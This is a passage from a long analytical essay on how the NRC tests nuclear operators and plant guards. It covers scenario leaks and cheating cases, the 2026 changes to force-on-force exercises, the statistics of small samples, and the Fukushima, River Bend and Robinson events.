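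The staff responded to the 2004 worry that they now had enough experience with the programme and also watched licensees' own exercises. In August 2016 the Commission approved 24 months, longer than the staff had sought a year earlier. Its one-sentence decision gives no reasons. Neither document compares how guards performed under short and long notice, so the 2004 worry remains unresolved.

Guards drill every quarter and hold a full exercise every year. Twelve weeks' notice leaves time for about one drill before the NRC arrives, while 24 months leaves time for eight drills and two exercises. The public benefits if the licensee uses that time to improve all its guards. But only one guard force takes part in the exercise, so a licensee could instead spend the time selecting and preparing that one, and the NRC would see the same good result.

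Knowing the date of a force-on-force test is much less useful to the guards than knowing the plan of attack. The licensee's planners get the scenario beforehand, so the test depends on them keeping it from the guards taking part.

The Energy Department, which protects weapons material at its own sites, adds smaller limited-notice performance tests to its big scheduled exercises. A few trusted people at the site help the department's assessors arrange these tests, and the guards get little or no warning. The tests can show how the guards on duty respond to an alarm on an ordinary night, but not whether they would win a long fight against a full attacking force, because that kind of fight takes weeks to stage safely. The NRC's programme has only scheduled exercises.

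The department also has a way to limit the value of knowing a scenario in advance. Each site has a catalogue of approved attack scenarios, and the assessors pick one, according to the NRC staff's background paper. The site's own specialists write the catalogue and a federal official approves it. How well this works depends on the size of the catalogue, because rehearsing thirty scenarios is good training, but guards can memorise the answers to three.

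### What surprise can't remove

Hospital inspections offer some evidence of how people behave when an inspector is present. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, visits them unannounced, so staff can't rehearse for a particular week.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted during the week of an unannounced accreditation visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, using admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*. Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03 percent of patients admitted during a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in the other weeks, a difference of roughly two deaths per thousand admissions.

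The effect was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. Barnett and colleagues estimated an adjusted difference of 0.38 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74. The lower end is close to zero, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain. Admissions and length of stay did not change significantly, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that hospitals turned patients away while the inspectors were there.

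The improvement didn't seem to come from the things inspectors concentrate on, such as hospital-acquired infections. Miller writes in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers suggested clinicians were more vigilant because someone was watching. That is a reasonable guess, but the study measured deaths and did not observe what clinicians did differently.

If the guess is right, surprise solves only part of the problem. It prevents people from preparing for a particular day, but once the test starts they know that someone is judging them. A simulator crew can see its evaluators, and a guard wearing laser sensors knows that the attack is an exercise. They may therefore perform better than they would on a quiet night with nobody watching, or worse if examinations make them nervous. The hospital figures can't be used to estimate the effect in a control room, but they do suggest that observation can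 change how people behave even when the work is familiar and the stakes are already high.

### When the answers get out

Section 55.49 of the NRC's regulations, *Integrity of examinations and tests*, forbids operators, applicants and licensees to compromise an examination. This covers any activity, regardless of intent, that affected the "equitable and consistent administration" of a test or would have done so if nobody had detected it. An instructor who accidentally leaves a scenario in a shared printer can therefore break the rule, even if a colleague finds it before any operator does.

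In the best-documented nuclear case, operators at Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in New York knew a significant part of their yearly simulator examination before they took it, in both 2005 and 2006. The NRC Office of Enforcement's *OE Annual Report* for 2007 attributes this to faults in how the licensee selected and validated its scenarios. The NRC issued a notice of violation in March 2007 and graded the finding White.

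Exam scenarios can easily leak during validation, when someone has to run each one on the simulator to make sure it works. The people best qualified to do this are often operators who must take the exam themselves. A licensee can avoid this by using instructors, or operators who have already taken that year's test, but this takes planning at a plant with few spare people.

The NRC's 2025 technical basis for grading such findings probably describes the same case, although it doesn't name the plant. Several security failures had affected most or all of the operators. The inspectors found no evidence that anyone had made an error in the real plant as a result, or that anyone would have failed a secure examination. They used both statistical and qualitative analysis to reach a White finding.

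For two years, the examination could not distinguish crews that could diagnose an accident from crews that knew which accident was coming. Because of the leak, nobody could determine later who would have failed, so the lack of proven harm doesn't show that the White finding was too harsh.

In another case, an examination repeated too many earlier questions, and the finding was only Green. The inspectors and the licensee found that scores on the repeated part were similar to scores on examinations without repeats. If operators averaged, for example, 91 percent on repeated questions and 90 percent on new ones, the repetition probably helped them little. Memory would be a likely explanation if the averages were 97 and 84 percent.

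This check has limits. If the repeated questions were harder than the fresh ones, similar scores could hide a real advantage. If nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, a difference can hardly show. The check works much better for written papers, which have dozens of questions, than for simulator tests, where a crew may face only two scenarios.

It is hard to avoid repeating scenarios because crews take the test in different weeks. Testing six crews on two scenarios each takes 12 scenarios without repeats. A licensee that writes only four has used them all by the end of the second week, and then relies on the first two crews not to discuss them with colleagues they work with every day.

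Examination material can also leak between plants. In the 1990s, licensees began writing more of the licensing examinations for new operators under a pilot programme. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 98-15* describes two of the resulting problems. In one, the training departments of two plants discovered through a mutual-aid agreement that their examinations were alike, and replaced the scenarios and questions that might have leaked. In the other, clerical staff found test items for a different plant in their fax machine. A team of contractors had been writing that plant's examination from three separate sites.

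The NRC later let licensees prepare these examinations routinely. Under its rule, *Licensed Operator Examination Requirements*, licensees that do so must have procedures to keep the material secure. People who see the examination sign an agreement, and the NRC warns them on the form that a breach may lead to cancelled examinations or enforcement action. They may still run the simulator during training, provided they don't choose what the applicants practise or give them feedback. According to the NRC's answers to common questions, a manager who has signed can still counsel an applicant about non-technical matters but can't offer technical guidance.

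After the examination, the people who had access to it sign again to declare that, to the best of their knowledge, they disclosed nothing. The declaration depends on their honesty and memory, but it shows who had access, which helps an investigator later.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* called the agency's oversight of licensing examinations effective, efficient and reliable. It also found gaps and unclear passages in NUREG-1021, the agency's examination standards, that could cause errors in licensing and requalification decisions.

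Guards can get answers early too. In January 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported on a test held the previous June at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose at least two of the four mock attacks. They did so much better that the site manager became suspicious and ordered an inquiry. Two members of the guard force had been able to watch the simulations shortly before the test. The inspector general concluded that the results were unreliable.

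Current and former guards then told the inspectors about older tricks, some from the 1980s. Colleagues had learned in advance which building the attackers would target, supervisors had swapped stronger guards into the tested shift, and some players had tampered with their laser sensors so that hits wouldn't register. Checking that the scenario had stayed secret would not have caught the last two. The leak itself was discovered only because someone had predicted the result before the test and noticed that the actual result didn't match. Evaluators elsewhere could do the same with little effort, by writing down beforehand how they expect each crew or guard force to perform.

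Ten years later the US Air Force found that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test, some of them by text message. Investigators found the messages while looking into illegal drug use; the testing system had not detected the cheating. By the end of January 2014 the Air Force had implicated 92 officers.

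The pass mark was 90 percent, and Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force secretary, did not think the officers had cheated to pass. Commanders had been using the scores to decide whom to promote, and officers believed they needed 100 percent. The Air Force removed nine commanders and made the test pass or fail, so a perfect score no longer brought an advantage. However, an officer who expects to fail still has a reason to look for the answers.

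### The end of routine NRC examinations

A lenient marker can pass an operator who should fail, even if the questions stay secret and nobody cheats. From 1987 to 1994, each operator had to pass an examination conducted by the NRC once during every six-year licence. The NRC's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) ended that requirement and assigned the agency's examiners to inspect the licensees' own programmes.

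The NRC argued that its examiners were largely repeating work that licensees already did. It had three kinds of evidence:

- Pass rates had risen through fiscal year 1991, from 83 to 91 percent for individuals and from 81 to 90 percent for the licensees' programmes.
- Of the first 79 programmes it evaluated, 10 were unsatisfactory (13 percent), compared with 6 of the next 120 (5 percent).
- In a pilot from August to December 1991, NRC examiners and licensees' evaluators marked the same crews independently, and their results agreed.

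The pilot is the most relevant of these because it tested the marking itself. But the NRC published no agreement rate alongside the rule, and even a high rate could mislead. If 90 percent of crews deserve to pass, an evaluator who passes every crew without looking will agree with a perfect examiner 90 percent of the time. The important figure is how often the two agree on the crews that should fail. The NRC offered partial evidence on this, reporting that the licensees' evaluators were "aggressive in finding deficiencies" and recommended more training for weak operators. But these evaluators were working beside federal examiners, and the hospital study gives some reason to wonder whether they would have been as strict alone.

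The rising pass rates have a similar weakness. The NRC was giving the examinations at the time, so the rise could mean either that licensees no longer needed the pressure or that the pressure was working.

Illinois made the second argument when the NRC asked for comments. Its nuclear safety department thought licensees were unlikely to improve, or even maintain, the quality of their training without periodic independent testing. It proposed that the NRC inspect crew examinations and also give every operator at a plant the same independent test, at the same time, once every six years. Testing everyone at once would also have kept crews from telling later ones what was on the test, but the plant would still have needed operators on duty.

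The state of Vermont said that the NRC had discovered an unsatisfactory requalification programme at the Vermont Yankee plant because of the rule the NRC was about to abolish. The NRC replied that its new inspections would have found the same problems, since its examiners would mark selected tests in parallel with the licensee and look at the whole training programme. That may be true, but it is hypothetical, while the existing system did find the problems.

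Of the 42 people and organisations that commented, 36 favoured the change. One of them, from the industry, pointed out that the NRC's examinations had done harm by leading licensees to rearrange their crews so that operators whose licences were about to expire could take the federal test together. The NRC was then examining teams assembled for the test.

The NRC promised to inspect each programme at least every two years, with possible exceptions for good performers. In effect, the agency replaced its own examinations with close inspection of everyone else's. The 2026 cuts to operator inspections reduce that scrutiny without restoring the NRC's own examinations.

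### Three safeguards in a mock attack

Congress was more worried about conflicts of interest in security tests and ordered the NRC to mitigate any that could influence the result of a mock attack. The agency does this in three ways.

The attackers in force-on-force tests are a separate force, and two teams fill this role at power plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, manages one, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. Since 2019 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has allowed licensees to propose further teams, subject to its approval. NRC inspectors and advisers from US Special Operations Command oversee each team and watch for conflicts of interest.

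The attackers are only partly independent, because the industry being tested manages them. In 2004 the institute chose Wackenhut, a security company, to supply its team. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the plants that the team would attack, and it had held the guard contract at Y-12 during the suspect test. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told lawmakers that year that the arrangement raised questions about the team's independence.

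The NRC also supplies the laser equipment and the weapons that fire blanks, all maintained to one standard. This makes it harder for either side to gain from a badly calibrated or doctored sensor. In 2018 the institute told the NRC that the industry would rather keep using the agency's equipment than develop voluntary standards for its own.

The NRC has written the attack scenarios with little input from the licensee. A licensee that wrote its own could steer the attackers towards its strongest defences without breaking any rule. It might do so unintentionally, because people design tests around the problems they have already thought of.

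When the NRC only observes a licensee's own exercise, none of the three safeguards applies, and the licensee supplies the attackers, the equipment and the plan. This mattered less while such observations supplemented NRC-run exercises.

### What the staff asked for, and what the Commission decided

The programme was already changing when the latest proposals arrived. In 2024 the Commission approved replacing one of the two exercises the NRC ran at each plant with a closer inspection of an exercise run by the licensee. The change took effect on 1 January 2026, at the start of the current three-year cycle.

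A month later, on 3 February, the staff asked to change it again. King, writing for the staff, proposed returning to two NRC-run exercises, both in a single visit, and ending inspections of the licensee's own exercise. Under the proposal, a licensee could choose to write the scenario itself, but the NRC would pick the target sets, the attack routes and the attackers' characteristics, and would have to approve the result. The NRC would also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, so losing one would no longer lead to a finding. Inspectors could still record other deficiencies.

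On 2 April, the Commission approved the new role for licensees and the new way of describing outcomes but rejected the second exercise, according to the NRC's decision memo. In this cycle, the NRC will run one exercise at each plant and inspect another run by the licensee. When inspecting the licensee's exercise, the Commission wants the staff to try using fewer inspectors, more technology, and a sampling method for watching the guards, attackers and controllers.

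It then went further than the staff had asked. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to stop running exercises at power plants and instead observe a single exercise conducted by the licensee.

| | Until the end of 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | Staff proposal, February 2026 | Commission's decision for 2026–2028 | Commission's plan after 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises run by the NRC, per plant and cycle | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
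| Licensee-run exercises that the NRC observes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Who writes the scenario for an NRC-run exercise | NRC | NRC | Licensee if it wishes, with NRC limits and approval | Licensee if it wishes, with NRC limits and approval | No NRC-run exercise |
| Does losing an NRC-run exercise lead to a finding? | Yes, Green | Yes, Green | Not by itself | Not by itself | No NRC-run exercise |

The staff must send the Commission a transition plan by June 2028. They must also consult outsiders about the consequences of giving up the NRC's laser equipment and the current mock attackers, so the Commission evidently expects to lose the first two safeguards. The memo does not specify who will write the scenarios after 2028 or how much the NRC will be able to change them.

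The savings are large. King's proposal would have cut the force-on-force inspection from a nominal 393 hours to 144 if the licensee wrote the scenarios, or 208 if the NRC did, and dropping one exercise would save about 32 more. Across all security inspections, King estimated a fall from 287 hours a year at each site to between 149 and 170. (Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) gives those last figures as the hours for mock attacks alone, but King's table shows that they include cybersecurity and other subjects.)

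The staff were also working on two changes that needed no vote. One would use a scoring system, developed by the industry and modelled on one at the Energy Department, to cap how many of the attackers' permitted capabilities a single scenario can combine. The other would drop certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entering through narrow openings in the security boundary, and check those weak points in other inspections. King conceded that both changes could give the impression that exercises no longer test the full design basis threat. That would be partly true for the openings, because guards would no longer have to stop anyone coming through one in exercises.

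### The argument over the new arrangement

Jeremy Groom, then acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, told Nuclear News that licensees "know their facilities better than we do" and that their input would make scenarios more realistic. The NRC would still choose the target. He also expected both sides to learn more if they stopped thinking about who had won.

Both points have some merit. A licensee knows which doors stick and which routes are slow, and inspectors may miss these things in a week of tours. A manager who fears a bad rating also has a reason to dispute the scenario, and perhaps to be less candid in the critique afterwards. The industry supported the change on similar grounds and told King's staff that it favoured improvement over pass-or-fail results.

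But someone who knows where a plant's defences are weak can write a very hard test or avoid those places, and the licensee bears the consequences of the result. The NRC's approval is supposed to prevent scenarios that avoid the weak places. It works best if the inspectors know the plant well enough to notice what a scenario leaves out, and the new system gives them much less time to learn about the plant. King estimates two days for two people to approve a licensee's scenarios.

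King compared the new role for licensees with two existing programmes. Licensees already write scenarios for emergency exercises, and they may write the examinations for new operators. The second comparison covers only the writing, because the NRC itself still judges applicants on their operating tests. The mock attacks will follow that model during the present cycle, and the NRC will interpret the results. After 2028 they will be more like requalification, where the licensee runs the test and the regulator watches part of it.

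The emergency comparison also has a gap, because licensees still report how often their emergency staff make the right decisions, a crude figure, while the NRC will have no official outcomes to count for mock attacks. King noted that the NRC would have to redesign its annual report to Congress for that reason. The public record of how many exercises the guards lost, which runs from 2018 to 2025, may therefore end, leaving no equivalent numbers to show whether the new system had made plants weaker.

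The staff's own paper lists several of the drawbacks. The quality of scenarios could vary between licensees, and the two sides would need a new way to settle disputes over them. People might see the NRC's oversight as less direct, and think licensees had become less accountable once a poor exercise no longer led to a violation. King presented these last two mainly as problems of perception that clear communication could address, but they are also fair descriptions of what the change does.

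King's case for a second exercise was stronger. If bad weather or some other problem spoiled the first, the inspectors could still finish their work without another trip. The Commission rejected the second exercise without explaining why in its memo. Some in the industry had told the staff that going back to two exercises would increase oversight, although others preferred two exercises in one visit to separate inspections.

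The final arrangement is close to what the industry eventually requested. In March 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that licensees write the scenarios for NRC-run exercises, subject to the NRC's approval. In July it asked the NRC to stop running exercises at power plants and let licensees lead them. In September it repeated the July request but said it could accept a compromise in which the NRC set the main features of a scenario and approved the details. The staff recommended the compromise. The Commission adopted it for this cycle and something close to the July request for the next. The industry may be right about the exercises, but licensees stand to gain from easier tests, so their preference is weak evidence that the tests will stay hard.

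### Whether observing counts as conducting

The Atomic Energy Act may limit how far the NRC can go. Section 170D, which sets the three-year cycle, says the Commission "shall conduct security evaluations", which must include force-on-force exercises.

On one reading of the law, the NRC must conduct the evaluation, but somebody else may run the exercise. Inspectors would meet that requirement by approving a licensee's scenario, watching the exercise and reaching their own judgement of the plant's security. The law also lets the Commission decide what it must do about conflicts of interest, so it may drop particular safeguards if others are enough.

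The other reading starts from the word "include". If the exercises are part of the evaluation, and the Commission must conduct the evaluation, it must conduct the exercises too. The duty to mitigate conflicts of interest fits this reading better, since it would be an odd instruction if Congress had expected the licensee to supply the attackers, the equipment and the plan.

The NRC's own papers make the first reading a little harder to defend. The staff's background paper calls the licensee's exercise programme "separate and distinct" from the exercises the NRC conducts, and says the NRC doesn't use its safeguards in the licensee's programme. To satisfy the law by observing, the agency would probably have to add some of those safeguards, such as choosing the target set, bringing in attackers from another company or testing the sensors itself. It would also need a plan for exercises that go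 wrong. King wrote that section 170D requires the NRC to evaluate whether a licensee can defend against the design basis threat, and that a single spoiled exercise could force a second inspection.

The NRC's lawyers had no legal objection to the February proposal, under which the NRC would run two exercises at every plant. Their opinion therefore doesn't settle whether the NRC may run none. The Commission's April memo contains no legal analysis of that later step.

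The new arrangements have begun to take effect. Groom said in April that the changes to outcomes and scoring would start within a few months, and on 9 July the NRC reissued the technical basis for grading security findings. Plants inspected early in 2026 may therefore have faced different rules from plants inspected later in the same cycle. The move to observation is further off, and the staff have until June 2028 to say which safeguards will remain after it.

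## How much a pass proves

A crew that passes its yearly simulator test has usually handled two scenarios on one day. Treating the pass as evidence about a real emergency means assuming that the plant's other crews are as good, that this crew would cope with accidents the test didn't include, and that it would do on the reactor what it did on the simulator. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the crew fully deserved its pass.

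### From one crew to the others

A licensee tests all its crews, but an NRC inspector watches only some of them. Suppose two of a plant's six crews are weak, and an inspector picks two crews at random. Six of the 15 possible pairs contain only strong crews, so the inspector has a 40 percent chance of missing both weak crews.

| Crews watched, out of six | Chance of seeing a weak crew if two are weak | Chance if only one is weak |
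|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 93% | 67% |

An inspector can watch a weak crew without seeing it fail. Suppose a third of a plant's crews are weak, and that a weak crew fails half the time while a strong one never does. An inspector who watches two crews then has only a 32 percent chance of seeing a failure.

The inspectors have the licensee's results for all six crews, so they aren't relying only on the two they watch. Watching those two lets them sample the licensee's marking. If the licensee's evaluators are lenient with every crew, one badly marked scenario may be enough to reveal it. But the inspectors will miss leniency that applies only to crews close to failing unless they watch one of those crews on a bad day.

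### What two wins can rule out

The same problem is worse for mock attacks, because each site has so few of them. Let p be the chance that a site's guards would lose an exercise of the kind the NRC runs. If the exercises are independent of each other, the chance of n wins in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a perfect record would come up only one time in 20:

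(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Exercises, all won | 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Winning both exercises in a three-year cycle rules out, at this level of confidence, only a loss rate above 78 percent. Guards who lose three attacks out of four would still win both exercises about one time in 16, which is too often to rule out that loss rate, though two wins don't mean it is likely.

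Getting the bound below 10 percent takes 29 straight wins. A site would need more than 43 years to collect them at two exercises every three years, and 87 years at the current rate of one NRC-run exercise per three-year cycle. The guards, barriers and plan would have changed many times by then, so the early wins would come from a defence that no longer existed.

Even the 78 percent bound is a little too low, because the two exercises took place in the same week with the same guard force and weren't really independent. If the second result only repeated the first, the site would have one trial's worth of evidence and a bound of 95 percent.

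The national total doesn't show how likely a particular site is to fall short. In 2025, 30 of the 33 completed exercises were effective, but they were spread across 18 sites, and the NRC planned only two at each. Every site might have the same 1-in-11 chance of falling short in an exercise, or 15 sites might always succeed while the other three fall short half the time. Either case would produce about three poor results a year, but the difference would matter a good deal to people who live near one of the three weaker sites.

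The national record can still help in judging a single site. Suppose we knew that the second world was the true one. Before any exercise, a site would have a 3-in-18 chance of being bad. A bad site wins twice in a row a quarter of the time and a good one always does, so after two wins the chance falls to 1 in 21. That is much more reassuring than the 78 percent, which comes from the site's two results alone. But it depends entirely on knowing the mix of good and bad sites beforehand, and here the mix is invented.

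Recording margins would give evaluators more information from a few trials than counting passes. In the invented tube rupture, the first crew isolated the damaged generator at minute 36, five minutes inside the limit. A crew that finished at minute 40 would have received the same mark. If a crew's margin shrank from 12 minutes to five to one over three years, its evaluators would have an important warning even though the crew passed each time.

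### From one accident to another

Some of the best evidence on how performance changes between scenarios comes from the International HRA Empirical Study, whose first results appeared in 2009. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a risk assessment that estimates how often people will fail at a task. The researchers checked analysts' predictions against the performance of 14 crews of licensed operators, who handled tube ruptures in a research simulator at Halden in Norway.

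In the basic version, the instruments showed which steam generator was damaged, and 13 of the 14 crews isolated it within the study's 20-minute limit. In the harder version, a steam line also broke, and the radiation alarms that normally indicate a tube rupture did not sound. Seven of the 14 crews missed the limit, although it was extended to 25 minutes. Crews' times varied widely, from about 10 to 21 minutes in the basic version and from roughly 20 to 45 minutes in the harder one.

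Both versions used the same crews and the same broken tube, and differed mainly in how much the panels showed. The share of crews that missed the limit rose from 7 percent in the basic version to 50 percent in the harder one. The researchers chose the limits, so these aren't failure rates for any real plant. But an examiner who had run only the basic version would have badly misjudged how the same crews would handle the harder one.

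It is hard to calculate how crews would perform in scenarios that nobody ran. The analysts' predictions varied with the method they used. A follow-up, the US HRA Empirical Study, had several teams of analysts apply the same method and found that their predictions could still differ. It also tested the crews on their own plant's training simulator, because the screens at Halden were unlike the panels they normally used. But it had only four crews and three scenarios. Even if all four crews had passed every scenario, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 53 percent.

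The operators at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant that lost three reactor cores after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, faced an accident outside anything they had practised. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which the American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists among the systems that can remove heat from a shut-down reactor without alternating-current power. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes that run through a tank of water, condenses and flows back down by gravity. The tank water boils off and leaves the building as a visible cloud.

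The operators knew how to work the condenser's valves. Between the earthquake and the tsunami, they started and stopped the condenser several times to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. The tsunami then flooded the generators and batteries. The panels went dark, and the loss of battery power caused the condenser's control logic to signal its valves to close. For hours, the people in the site's emergency centre believed that the condenser was working.

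Later inquiries found that none of the operators on shift had used the condenser in a real event before that day. Their procedures for a loss of power assumed that the batteries would keep the instruments working. So they had practised operating the condenser but had not practised working out, without instruments, whether it was running. When some indicator lights came back that evening, they opened the valves, saw only a little steam, worried that the tank was running dry and closed the valves again. Someone who had seen the condenser at full power would have known how much steam to expect.

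How much this mattered depends on when the condenser could have been restarted. JAEA's *Prediction of the Core Meltdown of the TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi NPS*, a computer analysis from Japan's atomic energy agency, compared the actual late start with an early one. The early start avoided the meltdown, but avoiding it was difficult with the late one. According to a public reply by the plant's owner, TEPCO (2011), a newspaper reported that a similar analysis by another Japanese body put the deadline at an hour after the tsunami. These results show that an hour or two of confusion made the meltdown harder to avoid, but not that a better-practised crew would have opened the valves in time without power.

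These operators trained under Japanese rules, so the case isn't evidence about the American examination, but the American industry still drew a lesson from it. INPO, the industry's safety institute, wrote that years of improvement had produced high confidence that the core could be protected in "any of the anticipated accident scenarios". A simulator pass supports the same kind of confidence, which covers only anticipated accidents.

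American crews may rarely practise some kinds of accident for ordinary reasons. The NRC's *Operating Experience Smart Sample (OpESS) FY 2010-02* (2010), a guide issued the year before Fukushima to help inspectors choose what to look at, gives two. Some procedures take too long to reach in the simulator time available. Other events, such as a prolonged loss of battery power, don't give evaluators a good way to assess decision-making.

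Exam authors prefer accidents that they can grade fairly, so they tend to leave out muddled ones, where a crew might do worst. This makes it hard to generalise from a pass. According to the NRC's guide for inspectors, the agency also sets no requirements for the amount or content of simulator training in a requalification programme.

### From the simulator to the plant

Operators at the River Bend plant in Louisiana learned things from their simulator that were untrue of their reactor. According to the NRC's *River Bend Station* (2015), the simulator misrepresented the leakage through the main feedwater valves and how the controller of a smaller feedwater valve behaved, and it gave the wrong alarms when a power supply for the reactor's protection system failed. This negative training complicated the operators' response when the real reactor shut down suddenly on 25 December 2014.

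Nine months earlier, an NRC licensing examination had revealed a fault in the simulator. All six applicants passed their operating tests, but during the tests the operators couldn't open the main steam isolation valves because the simulator modelled the pressure across them incorrectly. The NRC recorded a Green finding. The three faults that mattered in December were different, and they were still there when inspectors checked in January.

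The NRC rated the later finding White. Under its current grading rules, a simulator fault is rated Green unless it is related to real operator errors. The NRC reasons that many other things affect how people perform, including stress, the quality of procedures and the time available. This is true of any single fault, but the rule means a plant may get a mild rating for a serious flaw because no accident has yet exposed it.

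River Bend shows that a simulator can mislead, but not how well examination results usually predict what operators do in the plant. Researchers could test this directly by comparing crews' scores with their later conduct in real events. This would be difficult because serious events are rare and crews change. A crew that fails is also supposed to retrain and pass again before it returns to work, so researchers would seldom see a failing crew face a real emergency before retraining.

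The NRC has since built a database called SACADA, which collects crews' results from routine simulator training and should provide samples much larger than 14 crews. It can show which tasks crews find hard and which conditions make them harder, but all of its data still come from simulators.

### The fire at Robinson

A fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina on the evening of 28 March 2010 showed what can happen when a crew, a scenario and a simulator all differ from what training prepared people for. The NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010) reconstructs the event from plant data and interviews.

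At 18:52 a power cable failed and caught fire. The breaker that should have isolated it didn't open. One of the reactor's coolant pumps slowed, and the reactor shut down automatically. But the loss of power also left several drain valves open on the steam side, so steam kept flowing to the condenser and drawing heat out of the reactor. The coolant shrank as it cooled, its pressure fell, and at 19:00 emergency injection started by itself.

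The reactor cooled faster than the plant's limit of 100 degrees in an hour, and nobody on the crew noticed during the cooldown or afterwards. The operators could have closed the main steam isolation valves from the control room, but their emergency procedures didn't explicitly tell them to and they didn't think of it. The valves closed about 33 minutes into the event because an instrument circuit happened to lose power.

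During the same half hour, a valve closed and cut off the water that cools the seals of the coolant pumps. If those seals overheat, reactor coolant can leak through them. A second system also cooled the seals, but its supply tank was emptying, and the automatic switch to a larger tank had failed. The operators took 39 minutes to find the closed valve. They reopened it at 19:31, six minutes before the supply tank ran dry.

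At 22:34 the operators tried to reset the generator's protective relays without making sure that the original fault had cleared. This sent power back into damaged equipment and started a second fire. The event caused no measurable release of radiation. The NRC's analysts estimated that the chance of core damage had been about 1 in 24,000.

The operators were licensed, and their plant had a working requalification programme. The NRC's team reviewed individual requalification reports dated 11 February, about six weeks before the fire, and two years of crew evaluations. It also asked the operators how their training had affected what they did, and their answers are the most useful part of the report.

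Two of the operators said they had known the emergency injection was coming, because one coolant pump had stopped and the cooldown looked like the one they had seen on the simulator. But in the scenario they remembered, the reactor had been at 50 percent power, where losing a pump does lead to injection. The reactor was at full power that night, which makes injection less likely, so it should have made them suspicious. The NRC found no sign that training had covered the difference. The operators applied what they had correctly learned about one scenario to another, and so mistook a warning for normal behaviour.

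The simulator had also misled them about the closed valve. It modeled only the flow of water through the valve, not the valve's power supply, so when instructors simulated the relevant loss of power, the valve stayed open instead of closing as the real one did.

This team also differed from the regular crews that examination results usually describe. According to the NRC's guide for inspectors, the shift's technical adviser had been in the job for about a month. The senior reactor operator normally worked as a reactor operator, and the man working the rest of the panels normally worked as a senior reactor operator. Each might have passed in his usual role, but a regular crew's pass is weaker evidence about a team assembled from several crews.

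That third operator also spent roughly the first half hour on the fire procedure, as the licensee expected him to, which left nobody free to check the panels independently. The two people supposed to oversee the plant were busy deciding how to classify the emergency. The licensee had not run scenarios in which the fire procedure occupied an operator for that long, or any as complicated as the real event.

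The NRC later issued two White findings from the event, according to Eurasia Review's *Oversight At South Carolina Nuclear Plant Increased By NRC*. One was for inadequate operator training on the coolant pump seals and the other for failing to carry out required procedures after the shutdown.

The Robinson event shows that qualified crews can perform poorly, and why, but not how often they do. It would be unfair to conclude from it that examinations don't work. Investigators studied the event because it went badly, and teams of inspectors aren't sent to study shutdowns that crews handle well. The equipment also failed in several ways at once, and the plant's emergency procedure relied more on operators' own knowledge than was common at similar plants.

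### What a test does besides measuring

A defender of these tests could accept the arithmetic above and still argue that they have other important benefits. Operators learn from the scenarios and the critiques. Managers look after what they expect someone to examine. A hard scenario also exposes faults in procedures, equipment and the simulator. On this view, two mock attacks every three years are worth having even though an outsider can infer almost nothing from them about the odds of passing a third.

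The evidence best supports using these tests to find faults. A small sample matters much less for that purpose, because one failure can prove that a weakness exists even though one pass can't prove that there are none. The River Bend examination revealed a defect in the simulator on a day when every applicant passed. The NRC says the purpose of mock attacks is to identify significant deficiencies in the protective strategy, and doesn't claim that they measure how often the guards would win.

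A test meant to estimate how often crews fail needs scenarios that resemble the emergencies the plant is likely to have, while one meant to find faults should use the hardest plausible scenarios, with too few people, missing instruments and two procedures to follow at once. The NRC's guide for inspectors recommends the harder kind after Robinson because it may expose significant weaknesses in crews, procedures and training. Crews would presumably fail these scenarios more often, so a licensee whose failure rate can bring it a White finding has a reason to keep them out of the graded examination and use them only in training, where the results don't count.

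Evidence that tests train people is more mixed. Psychologists have repeatedly found, mostly with students and written material, that people remember something better after recalling it than after rereading it. An older study for the NRC found strong technical grounds for using plant-specific simulators to license operators. The data supporting their use in training were weaker, although experts believed that such simulators, properly used, gave the most effective training. After the Robinson fire, every crew there went through a week of remedial training, including three scenarios as complex as the event. NRC inspectors watched three crews during parts of the training and concluded that it had corrected the weaknesses. However, they were judging crews on a simulator soon after the lesson, when anyone performs best. Practice can also teach the wrong thing, as it did at Robinson, where a training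 scenario had taught operators to expect the injection.

The claim that tests deter neglect is plausible but has the least support. The rise in pass rates under NRC-run examinations is ambiguous evidence, and the hospital study suggests that people try harder during a visit, not that they stay prepared for one.

These benefits also depend on somebody acting on the results. The NRC's team at Robinson read six sets of crew evaluations from the two years before the fire. Four contained criticisms similar to the problems seen during the fire. In February 2008 a crew hadn't known that valves dumping steam to the condenser were open, and hadn't tried to control the reactor's temperature. In February 2009 another crew was slow to spot a fault in the same valves. The evaluators had recorded the problem, but the NRC found that their emphasis on monitoring had not raised performance to the level needed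 on the night of the fire.

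## What automation does to operators' skill and attention

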